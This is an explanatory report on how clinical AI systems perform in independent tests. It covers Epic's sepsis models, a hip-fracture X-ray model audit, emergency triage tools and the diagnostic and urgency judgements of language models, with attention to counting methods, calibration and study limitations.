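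The second reason is how studies count. Epic's model produces a new score for each patient every 15 minutes. Most studies count each patient once and check whether the score ever crossed the threshold before sepsis began. Using this method, Tuttle and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. Then, for each hour of the same patients' stays, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. This gave an AUROC of 0.62 and a PPV of about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

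For example, if a man without sepsis stays in hospital for three days with a constantly high score, the per-patient count records one false alarm and the hourly count records about 70. For patients with sepsis, the per-patient count uses only scores from the eight hours before onset, so it also leaves out any earlier false alerts. Patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, so they had little time to set off an alarm.

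Both ways of counting are valid. A hospital that wants to know how many patients with sepsis the alarm will flag in time needs the per-patient figures. The hourly count is closer to the situation of a nurse who sees a high score and wonders whether the patient will develop sepsis in the next few hours. The hourly figures also depend on choices, such as the eight-hour window, and they leave out patients whose sepsis began in the first two hours. The paper by Tuttle and colleagues is a preprint from one hospital group. It also cites a study of four hospital systems in which the gap was smaller, with an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 per stay and 0.75–0.85 per prediction, using a 12-hour window.

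Alert settings also affect the result. Many hospitals let staff mute an alert for some hours after it goes off. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hourly AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that in patients who went on to develop sepsis, early false alerts triggered the mute, which then silenced later alerts that were correct.

The third reason is that staff act on alerts. If an alert correctly warns of sepsis and a doctor gives antibiotics in time, the patient's organs may never fail. The record then shows an alert and no sepsis, which looks like a false alarm. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient who would otherwise have had neither. If those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, the patient is more likely to be counted as a sepsis case, and the alert as correct.

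The table applies both effects to the earlier example, in which the alarm flags 187 of 1,000 patients. The numbers of patients affected are invented.

| | Recorded sepsis cases | Flagged cases | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff do not see the alerts | 40 | 24 | 60% | 13% |
| Treatment prevents sepsis in 6 flagged patients | 34 | 18 | 53% | 10% |
| Orders after an alert add 10 flagged patients to the count | 50 | 34 | 68% | 18% |

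In the second row, the alarm has helped six patients and looks worse as a result. A silent trial avoids both distortions because nobody acts on the output, but for the same reason it cannot show whether the alerts would help patients. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers should judge medical AI by its effect on patients' outcomes, and recommends silent trials as a safe step before more expensive randomised ones. Once the alarm is live, a hospital can still make a fair comparison by hiding a random share of alerts, as the Copenhagen researchers did with cardiac arrest alerts. This requires ethical approval because some of the hidden alerts will be correct.

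### The audit of a hip-fracture model

In 2022, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues published an audit of a medical AI system, the first such report they knew of. They had built the model themselves, a neural network for detecting hip fractures on X-rays, and trained it on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. Liu and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner, used the audit as the worked example for their method.

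The first test used 400 X-rays from the hospital's emergency department, half of them showing a fracture. The model had not been trained on images from any of these patients. Five radiologists read the same X-rays on high-quality monitors, without any clinical details. The model's AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for the radiologists. It caught 95.5% of the fractures with a specificity of 99.5%, and no doctor in the study matched either figure. These results alone would have given a hospital good reason to buy the model.

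The researchers then tested the model on 81 X-rays from Stanford University's hospital in California. The AUROC was 0.980, nearly as good as before, but the sensitivity fell to 75%, with the model missing 10 of the 40 fractures. It still gave most broken hips higher scores than healthy ones, but many of those scores now fell below the threshold chosen in Adelaide. The researchers considered the model clinically unusable at Stanford with that threshold.

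Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 brought the sensitivity back to about 97% but produced five false alarms among the 41 healthy hips. The researchers chose the new threshold after seeing the results, so it would need another test on new patients. A hospital can change the threshold this way only if the software lets it see the scores and adjust the setting. If the software displays only "fracture" or "no fracture", the hospital can still discover that the software misses a quarter of the fractures, but it has to ask the vendor to fix the problem.

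A radiologist found another fault in the Adelaide results by looking at each of the model's errors. The model had made only 10 errors on the 400 X-rays, and the usual comparisons by age, sex and type of fracture showed nothing alarming, but the radiologist noticed that several of the misread hips were misshapen. The team then checked all 400 images and found six with severe deformities or signs of Paget's disease, which disrupts the structure of bone. The model had misread three of the six, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. If the 74-year-old woman in the running example has Paget's disease, the overall error rate is a poor guide to how likely the model is to misread her X-ray.

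Six patients are too few to measure an error rate, since three errors in six are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept this and describe the audit as a search for possible dangers, which later tests should confirm. Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring such cases and, if the problem proves real, not using the software on deformed hips.

The model also missed one badly displaced fracture, the kind a doctor would consider easy. The researchers examined heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. The maps often showed little activity along the outer edge of the bone, even where the break was obvious. This concerned the researchers, but they drew no firm conclusion from it. The heat maps required access to the model's internals. The rest of the audit, including the discovery of both main faults, required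 only the X-rays, the scores and the patients' outcomes, so a hospital could have done it with a vendor's product.

The results do not apply to patients with metal implants, whom the researchers excluded because the model cannot read their X-rays. This removed 27% of the hips in Adelaide. A department that treats many older people would need to find out how the software handles such images before relying on it. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* now calls for tests on images with severe metal interference and unusual anatomy during the silent stage, before the system's output can affect care.

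### What outside testing cannot show

Testing a system from the outside often doesn't reveal why it failed, and even when its output is correct, it may have reached it for a bad reason. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, found that a model can use facts about the patient and the care process when it appears to be relying on how the bone looks. If a hospital used a portable X-ray machine for its most badly injured patients, a model could learn to associate that machine's images with fractures. The model would seem accurate in tests, but could start making errors when the hospital bought new equipment.

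A hospital can test a suspicion like this by changing one input at a time, but only if someone has thought of it. Automated explanations are not a dependable substitute. Panigutti and colleagues used one to find out why their model predicted too many mood disorders in young Black patients on Medicaid. One of the three most influential items was a code for having given birth, although the group with the worst result was all men. The output alone does not show whether the explanation covered a wider group than the ranking did or the method had produced something meaningless.

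Rare cases are hard to test because the hospital sees so few of them. If a model reads 20 X-rays of patients with Paget's disease without a mistake, its true error rate could still be almost 14%. To measure an error rate near 50% to within 10 points, a hospital would need 97 such patients. Finding them would take about 6,500 hip X-rays, if deformed bones are as common as they were in the Adelaide test. A department that sees a condition once a year will never have enough cases for a local test.

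Finally, a test's results apply only to the version and settings that the hospital tested. In the review of eye-imaging systems, only 27% of the studies clearly reported which version of the model they used. Tuttle and colleagues tested the general version of Epic's model as it ran in late 2024. If Epic re-tunes the model to a hospital's own patients, the model will probably perform better, but the hospital will need a new silent trial.

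## What did independent tests of sepsis alarms find?

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a penalised logistic regression, a method that keeps the formula's weights small so that it does not follow chance patterns in the training data. Its scores ran from 0 to 100. Epic kept the formula secret, so hospitals had to judge the alarm by its results, but for the first three years they had little independent evidence.

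### Version 1 in Michigan and Houston

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis alarm on 38,455 hospital patients, counting an alert whenever the score reached 6. The alarm flagged 6,971 patients (18%), of whom about 840 had sepsis, or roughly one in eight. It missed 1,709 (67%) of the patients with sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63. The hospital could have caught more cases by lowering the threshold, but the alarm would then have flagged even more patients.

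Harris Health, a public hospital system in Houston, switched on the same model in December 2022, more than a year after the Michigan results came out. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 adult visits to its two emergency departments during 2023. Again at a threshold of 6, the alarm went off in 7,183 of them. Epic recommends checking whether sepsis follows within six hours of an alert. By that standard, 550 alerts were correct, a PPV of 7.6%, and the researchers reported a sensitivity of 14.7%. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

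The sensitivity may have been even lower. Of the 5,433 patients with sepsis, the alarm never went off for 3,180 and went off outside the six-hour window for another 1,703. The researchers left those 1,703 out of the sepsis total when they calculated the 14.7%. If those patients are counted as not flagged in time, the sensitivity is 550 out of 5,433, or 10%. Elsewhere, Ostermayer and colleagues put the number of patients with an alert in the six hours before sepsis at 1,126, about twice the figure in their main results, and they don't explain the difference. That count would give a sensitivity of 21%. On any of these figures, at least three-quarters of the patients with sepsis had no timely alert.

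The researchers also simulated an alarm that went off at random. Its specificity was about the same as the Epic model's, 95%, because an alarm that rarely goes off will rarely flag patients without sepsis. But its sensitivity was only 1.3%. Epic's model was therefore clearly better than chance, though it gave little help to doctors who were often treating sepsis without it. Staff could see the model's alerts, which may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to define sepsis. That would have made the model look better than it was.

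Performance also varied between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the reasons, which compared nine hospitals using more than 800,000 patient encounters between 2020 and mid-2022. Researchers at Northwell Health in New York later pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* gives the sepsis model's average AUROC as 0.65, below the range that Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. The reply is fair, and a hospital can infer very little about the current version from the 0.65.

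But many hospitals have not moved to the current version. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, according to Epic's own count, published in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

### How an alarm can echo the doctor's suspicion

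One weakness of version 1 was that its inputs included antibiotics. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model's score could rise because of the doctor's own judgement.

Suppose the 74-year-old woman arrives at 2 pm. At 2:20 a doctor notices her fever and confusion, suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The software includes that order when it recalculates her score at 2:30, and the alarm goes off. At 4 pm her laboratory results show failing organs, and she meets the formal definition of sepsis. An auditor who compares the time of the alarm with the time of diagnosis will credit the alarm with 90 minutes' warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis ten minutes before it went off.

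A developer can introduce this fault by accident. In old hospital records, patients on antibiotics have sepsis far more often than other patients, so fitting a model for accuracy will give antibiotics a large weight. The fitting method doesn't account for the prediction coming too late to be useful. If the developer's definition of sepsis also requires an antibiotic order, the link is even stronger, because the model is then partly predicting one of its own inputs.

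An auditor can check whether a model's scores merely reflect doctors' suspicions by discarding every score from after a doctor first showed suspicion. University of Michigan researchers did this for version 1. When they used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment, the model was no more accurate than a coin toss, according to the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024).

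The effect on sensitivity can be large. If an alarm flags 60 of 100 patients before they meet the definition of sepsis, but doctors have already ordered antibiotics for 45 of the 60, its sensitivity is 60% by the usual count. Only 15 of the 100 patients had an alert before their doctor suspected anything. (These numbers are invented.)

A hospital that could read the formula would have seen immediately that it used antibiotic orders, and could have asked Epic to remove that input. Without the formula, a hospital can still come to suspect this by comparing the times of alerts and orders, if its records keep both. Removing antibiotics from the inputs may not completely stop the model from echoing doctors' suspicions. For example, doctors often order a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in severe sepsis, because they are already worried, so the presence of a result can reveal their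 concern whatever its value.

### The second version in four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by those before it. Tuttle and colleagues report that the developers selected the model's 66 inputs from 900 candidates. Wong and colleagues write that the new version dealt with earlier concerns about the method, and a hospital can now tune it to its own patients. Version 2 is also much harder to follow than version 1, even for someone with a complete copy of the model.

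Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2 at three sites. For these figures, Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from Epic in February 2025. A hospital cannot consult that meeting to learn which patients Epic tested or how it defined sepsis. The figures could still be right, and independent tests have since found similar ones.

Wong and colleagues carried out the largest of these tests, covering 227,091 emergency and hospital visits at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital that serves many patients who cannot pay. Of the patients, 7,401 had sepsis. Each health system tuned the model to its own patients before switching it on. Version 2 then raised the alerts, while version 1 scored the same patients without raising any.

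For each health system, the researchers found the threshold at which version 2 caught 60% of sepsis cases, so that they could compare the number of false alarms at the same sensitivity.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
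| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and threshold. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV at the same sensitivity ranged from 7% to 14%.

At 60% sensitivity, the false alarm rate differed greatly between hospitals. Calculated from the specificities, there would be about 163 false alarms per 1,000 patients at Michigan and 39 at MetroHealth. OHSU had a higher PPV than MetroHealth, even though the model was worse at separating patients with sepsis from those without it there, because sepsis was more than three times as common among OHSU's patients.

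The thresholds also differed too much for one hospital to copy another's. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases. With Emory's threshold of 37, it would have had fewer alerts but missed more patients. Epic's recommended starting threshold of 25 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three. Without local validation, a hospital cannot know whether the recommended threshold would catch more or fewer than 60% of its own cases.

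Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital than sepsis that begins on a ward. At Emory and MetroHealth, where the model did best, most cases began in the emergency department. At Michigan and OHSU, which treat more patients with complicated illnesses, most began later. That is encouraging for emergency departments, and Tuttle and colleagues cite another study that found an AUROC of 0.90 across 35,076 emergency visits. But Wong and colleagues did not report separate results for the emergency department, so their explanation rests on comparing four health systems that also differ in other ways.

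Version 2 also appears to depend less than version 1 did on what doctors have already ordered. When Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among patients the model correctly flagged, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site.

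### The patients missing from the results

The last row of the table concerns patients who became seriously ill very early. Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores during a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. Patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour, before a blood count was available, therefore had no usable score. Wong and colleagues excluded them, which removed 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases.

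Excluding these patients is reasonable in a study of prediction, since the model had no chance to flag them, but an emergency department still has to treat them. Counting them as missed cases lowers the alarm's sensitivity from 60% to 42% at Michigan, 48% at MetroHealth, 51% at OHSU and 54% at Emory. Doctors may have recognised many of these patients without help, because people who meet the criteria so quickly often look very ill. A hospital can shorten the gap by processing blood counts faster.

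Almost all of these studies also miss patients whose sepsis neither a doctor nor the alarm detected. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so these patients count as not having sepsis and the alarm's silence counts as correct. They would benefit most from a good alarm, but data from the health record alone cannot show how many of them there were. Finding them would require doctors to read the notes of patients who had no alert and no treatment.

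Staff saw the version 2 alerts during the study, so the alerts may have led to some of the orders that define sepsis. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch from version 1, and all four health systems had already been using that version's alerts. The researchers wanted to run both models silently but could not, because the hospitals depended on the alarm for patient care.

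Even the better model produces too many alerts. For each patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff would have had to deal with or mute 21 to 35 high scores. Older patients account for many of the false alarms. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 without local tuning and found a specificity of 99% in patients under 34 but 68% in those over 69. If the 74-year-old woman did not have sepsis, she would still have had about a one-in-three chance of being flagged during her stay.

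Wong and colleagues checked whether performance differed by age, sex, race and ethnicity. It varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but they found no large differences beyond that. They did not measure whether version 2 reduced deaths, and they call for studies that do.

### The children's model

Epic also offers hospitals a model for children, which Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio developed. Sepsis is much rarer in children than in adults, but more than 10% of the children who have it die in hospital.

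A 2026 study in *JAMA Pediatrics* tested the children's model on records of 166,943 visits to eight emergency departments in New York, according to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*. Only 189 of those visits involved sepsis within 24 hours of arrival. The model identified 36% of these cases, or about 68, and gave early warning of 30%. Its PPV was 3%. It identified only 22% of cases among Black children, and it also did worse for children under five and in smaller community hospitals.

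The low PPV partly reflects how rare sepsis was. About one visit in 880 involved sepsis, so an alert raised the probability from roughly 0.1% to 3%. The published figures imply that the alarm flagged about 2,300 visits, or 1.4% of the total, which is not many for eight departments. The missed cases are more worrying than the low PPV. The researchers warned that an alarm with such low sensitivity could give staff a false sense of security and delay their own assessment of a child.

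TechTarget also reports a negative predictive value of 99%, meaning that at least 99% of children without an alert did not have sepsis. This is not reassuring, because 99.9% of all the children did not have sepsis.

The overall sensitivity of 36% is based on 189 cases and has a margin of error of about 7 points. The model therefore probably misses between 57% and 71% of cases like these, which is poor even at the favourable end. The 22% sensitivity for Black children is much less certain. If a quarter of the children with sepsis were Black, the model would have caught about 10 of 47, and its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 12% to 35%. The gap between Black children and children overall could then be very large or almost nothing. To measure a sensitivity of 22% to within 5 points, researchers would need about 264 Black children with sepsis, which is more than this study had across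 all races. The result is a good reason to test the model on more Black children, and hospitals should watch for missed cases among them without waiting for a precise estimate.

Epic replied that the researchers had judged the model by the Phoenix criteria, a recent definition of childhood sepsis, while the model uses different criteria. This mismatch could explain many of the false alarms, but it is a weaker excuse for the missed cases. The Phoenix criteria require signs of failing organs, so children who meet them are generally very ill. A hospital would want an alarm to flag these children whichever definition its developers chose.

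The company also said that each hospital validates and configures the model for its own patients. The New York results may therefore partly reflect the settings at those eight departments. The researchers had criticised a federal scheme that rewards hospitals for using sepsis software, saying it could encourage them to rely on this model. Epic answered that hospitals can qualify with any sepsis detection tool, including other companies' tools.

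Epic cited a 2025 study at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta, in which children with sepsis received intravenous fluids sooner, as evidence that the model works. The study appears to be *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), which was published in the journal Epic named, although its summary does not identify the vendor or the hospitals. The paper compared visits to two children's emergency departments before and after the alarm went live. When a score crossed the threshold, a nurse saw an alert, and the team held a short "sepsis huddle" to decide what to do.

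| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 268,102 | 331,061 |
| Sepsis cases | 741 (0.28%) | 1,114 (0.34%) |
| Average time to first antibiotic | 112 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Deaths within 30 days | 45 (6.1%) | 52 (4.7%) |

Children also received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone. The evidence for earlier antibiotics is borderline, since the results are compatible with anything from a 19-minute improvement to no change. The fall in deaths could easily be due to chance, as the results fit anything from 3.5 fewer deaths per 100 children with sepsis to slightly more deaths than before.

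The share of visits with recorded sepsis also rose by about a fifth. If the alerts led staff to recognise milder cases they would previously have missed, the death rate among sepsis patients would have fallen even if the alarm saved no one. Other changes between 2021 and 2024, including the easing of the pandemic, could have affected both patients' illnesses and their care. The researchers found that the model was less accurate than the vendor had reported, yet treatment was faster, which suggests that the huddles may have contributed as much as the predictions.

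### Studies that found a benefit in adults

The studies that found benefits measured what happened to patients after staff began using an alarm, which AUROC and PPV do not measure. A fairly accurate alarm can make no difference to patients, and an alarm can help the patients it flags even if it misses many other cases.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) and tested it with about 590,000 patients in five hospitals. In *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI in sepsis care, Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025) credit it with reducing deaths. They report an AUROC of 0.97 on the developers' data and 0.88 in live use, with a PPV of about 27%. Patients were treated sooner when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

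The comparison with slower confirmations is the main weakness of this evidence. Every patient in it had an alert, and there was no group treated without TREWS. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts quickly when sepsis was easy to recognise and treat, and slowly when cancer or heart failure made the diagnosis doubtful. Patients in the second group might have died more often even without an alarm. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, but a doctor's reasons for hesitating often go unrecorded. Papareddy and colleagues also mention criticism that the analysis left out false alerts and patients who had received antibiotics before the alert, which would exclude two ways an alarm can fail.

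Researchers at the University of California San Diego developed COMPOSER, a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers). In a 2024 study, they compared patients before and after the university's emergency departments began using it, and found better sepsis care and fewer deaths afterward. This comparison at least includes a period without the alarm, but as in the children's study, anything else that changed at the time could also have affected the results. A department that installs a new alarm usually also trains its staff and draws attention to sepsis, which might help even without the model.

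The San Diego team has since tried a version that adds a language model to read clinical notes. In a small pilot it had a sensitivity of 68–72% and a PPV of 32–36%, which Papareddy and colleagues call promising but not yet proven at scale. Wong and colleagues note that COMPOSER, TREWS and Sepsis Watch (built by Duke University for its own hospitals) have generally had higher reported AUROCs than Epic's version 2. The studies differ in patients, definitions and counting methods, so the gap may not reflect a difference between the models.

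MetroHealth ran a randomised trial of Epic's alarm in its emergency department and published the results in 2022, before it adopted version 2. In the trial, the alarm went to both clinicians and pharmacists and led to earlier antibiotics. Staff saw alerts for only a randomly chosen group of patients, so that group should have differed from the other only in the alarm and the response to it. This makes the trial better evidence of cause and effect than the studies of TREWS and COMPOSER. But it was a quality-improvement project at one hospital, and faster antibiotics do not guarantee that more patients survive.

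The MetroHealth result may have been better than those in Michigan and Houston because an alert can help even when the doctor already suspects sepsis. If it also reaches a pharmacist, who can prepare the drug and follow up on a delayed order, the patient may be treated sooner. In Houston, by contrast, the alert appeared when a clinician opened the patient's chart, and Ostermayer and colleagues did not measure whether it changed the timing of treatment. The MetroHealth trial tested the alarm together with the pharmacists' response, so another hospital that installs only the software should not expect the same benefit.

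The hospitals had very different levels of access to their systems. San Diego's researchers had COMPOSER's code, training data and development records, and the Johns Hopkins team had the same for TREWS, so both could investigate a failure and change the model. MetroHealth had Epic's scores, its own patient records and control over who saw the alerts, but it could not freely inspect and rewrite the model. It could still run the strongest of the three studies, a randomised trial, because that requires only the alerts and the outcomes. If the trial had found no benefit, MetroHealth would have had to rely on Epic to find and repair any fault inside the model.

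## What did tests of AI triage and AI diagnosis find?

A triage tool has to rank every arriving patient by urgency, which no laboratory test measures. An auditor therefore cannot check it against laboratory results, as they could a sepsis alarm. Researchers instead compare triage tools with something they can record, such as admission, intensive care or the opinion of a panel of doctors. Each of these measures leaves out part of what a triage nurse has to judge.

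### Triage tools that predict an outcome

Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, analysed what happened when three emergency departments in one American health system introduced a triage tool between May 2021 and April 2023. The tool uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival. From these it estimates the probability of three outcomes: critical care (death in hospital or a stay in intensive care), emergency surgery, and admission. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2, the most urgent levels. For other patients, the probability of admission guides the choice between levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommendation and a short written explanation within seconds, and can choose a different level.

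Using three outcomes is better than using admission alone, but some urgent patients have none of the three. For example, a man with a severe allergic reaction may get adrenaline and go home the same day. A model trained on such records may rate the next patient like him as low risk, and the nurse would then have to overrule it.

The researchers compared the 180 days before each department switched the tool on with the 180 days after. The counts for levels 1 and 2 below are the total minus the published counts for the other levels.

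| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1–2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4–5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Median length of stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Nurses put far more patients in levels 4 and 5, whom the departments could treat in a fast-track area. Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool, after adjusting for other differences between the two periods. They also argue that the time saved allowed the departments to handle the extra visits.

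The easing of the pandemic could also explain these figures. The number of patients in levels 1 and 2 hardly changed, while the total rose by almost 8,000. If more people with minor complaints came in as the pandemic eased, the share of low-urgency patients would have risen and the median stay would have fallen even without the tool. The two consecutive 180-day periods also fell in opposite halves of the year, when different illnesses are common. The departments started using the tool on different dates, which makes it less likely that a single outside event explains the change, but a comparison with similar departments that had no tool would have given stronger evidence.

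Faster flow does not show that nurses ranked patients more accurately. To test accuracy, an auditor has to count how many patients in levels 4 and 5 turned out to be critically ill before and after the tool was introduced. The economic analysis also leaves out patients who left before a doctor decided where they should go, and these may include patients whom nurses wrongly ranked as low priority. The share who left barely changed, from 2.3% to 2.2%, so the tool does not seem to have driven more people away, but these figures do not show what happened to those patients afterward.

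Hospitals have a financial reason to adopt such a tool even without that evidence. Levin and colleagues estimate that the change added $12.6 million to the health system's operating margin if most of a department's costs are fixed, or $0.9 million if every extra visit costs as much as the average one. Both estimates assume that the tool caused the extra visits. The study's authors include employees of Danaher Diagnostics and Radiometer, which sell diagnostic products.

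In New York, Mount Sinai researchers compared a model with nurses at predicting which emergency patients would be admitted. The study involved more than 500 emergency nurses at seven hospitals and covered nearly 50,000 visits over two months, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. The model, which the researchers had trained on more than a million earlier visits, predicted admissions accurately, and adding the nurses' predictions did not significantly improve the results. Predicting admissions helps hospitals plan beds but gives little guidance on whom to treat first.

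### Ranking patients correctly and getting the risk right

Ashour (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI triage and remote triage. Four of them tested models that predict critical illness or deterioration in adult emergency departments, and the models' pooled AUROC was 0.874. In the four studies that allowed a direct comparison, the AI models had AUROCs 0.065 to 0.120 higher than conventional triage.

The pooled figure is an average of quite different results. Its 95% confidence interval, 0.845 to 0.898, describes how precisely the studies estimate that average. A hospital about to install such a model needs the prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new study would probably fall, which runs from 0.803 to 0.922. Even that range is uncertain, because it is based on only four studies.

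Ashour found that many of the studies did not test their models on patients from elsewhere and reported too little about calibration. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about one in ten of the patients it gives a 10% risk of critical illness should become critically ill. The AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients.

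Suppose a tool recommends level 2 for anyone with a predicted risk of at least 10% (an invented threshold). At a new hospital, it predicts exactly half of each patient's true risk. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUROC, the most commonly published measure, is still 0.874 and does not detect the error. But a woman with a true risk of 16% now gets a prediction of 8%, so the tool recommends level 3 and she waits longer.

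A hospital can check a model's calibration without seeing inside it. The hospital groups past patients by predicted risk, then compares the predicted risk in each group with the share of patients who became critically ill. It cannot do this if the software stores only the recommended triage level and not the probabilities.

Ashour also projected that, for every 10,000 visits, AI triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer cases of critical illness but wrongly move 45 to 120 more patients up the queue. These projections are based on assumptions about thresholds and how common critical illness is, not on observations in a hospital.

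### OpenAI's o1 on 76 emergency cases

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested how well two OpenAI language models, o1 and GPT-4o, could suggest diagnoses from the records of 76 randomly selected patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The models and two senior doctors read the same text for each case as it stood at triage, after the emergency doctor's evaluation, and at admission. At each stage, each model and doctor could name up to five diagnoses. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing which doctor or model had written them. When the researchers asked them to guess, they nearly always said they couldn't tell.

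The table gives the share of cases in which a list contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

| | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| At admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right in nine more cases than one doctor and thirteen more than the other. By the time patients were admitted, its lead over the better doctor had shrunk to two cases. The model's lead was largest when the least information was available, which is when an emergency department most needs help.

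The comparison was narrow. The two doctors were internal medicine specialists who read records, while an emergency doctor can see that a patient is grey and sweating. The cases ran from triage to admission, so the sample apparently includes nobody who went home and cannot show how often the model would suggest a frightening diagnosis for a patient with a minor illness. Brodeur and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, because emergency decisions are often about who needs treatment first and where a patient should go, and the exact diagnosis comes later.

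In a separate experiment with teaching cases, they counted how many dangerous diagnoses, the kind a doctor must not miss, each participant included at triage. An earlier version of the model, o1-preview, typically included 92% of them, which was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the doctors. This may matter more to an emergency department than the lead in overall accuracy.

An average over 76 patients also doesn't show which kinds of patients the model gets wrong. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield makes this point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, noting that errors might be concentrated among older people, those who don't speak English or those with unusual symptoms. o1 was wrong at triage in only 25 cases, so error rates for separate groups would have been very uncertain. In the same collection, Aldo Faisal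 of Imperial College London objects that outsiders cannot fully audit the model because it is a closed commercial product whose training data is a trade secret. Faisal leads a project building an open alternative.

The paper's first version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, appeared in December 2024, sixteen months before *Science* published the final version. By then, OpenAI had replaced o1. Newer models probably score higher, but outsiders cannot test them on the same 76 cases because privacy rules prevent the hospital from sharing the records.

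### Chatbots that judge urgency

People may use ChatGPT Health, an OpenAI product for the public, to decide whether to go to an emergency department. Another Mount Sinai team tested it on 60 scenarios from 21 specialties and compared its advice with a consensus of doctors, according to a Becker's Hospital Review report on the *Nature Medicine* paper. The team varied details such as the patient's race, gender and access to care, which produced 960 interactions. The chatbot handled obvious emergencies such as strokes well, but rated more than half of the emergencies as less urgent than the doctors had.

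Its warnings about suicide also appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm, which is a sign of greater danger.

The 960 interactions came from 60 scenarios, each used 16 times, so they can't be counted as 960 independent patients. If a quarter of the scenarios were emergencies, the result would depend on 15 scenarios, each accounting for almost 7 percentage points. The study is good evidence that the chatbot can underestimate serious illness, but weaker evidence of how often this happens among the people who use it.

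*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gives the exact rate of under-triage as 51.6% and examines how much of it came from the test's design. The original researchers had told the chatbot to answer with one letter from A to D, to use only the information in the message and not to ask questions, although a person at home could answer them. In one set of tests, a more natural conversation raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. In a closer repetition of the original, however, letting the model answer in its own words lowered accuracy slightly, and the best results came from naturally worded questions that still required a letter. These results show that format affects accuracy, but they do not support the conclusion that exam-style answers caused the errors.

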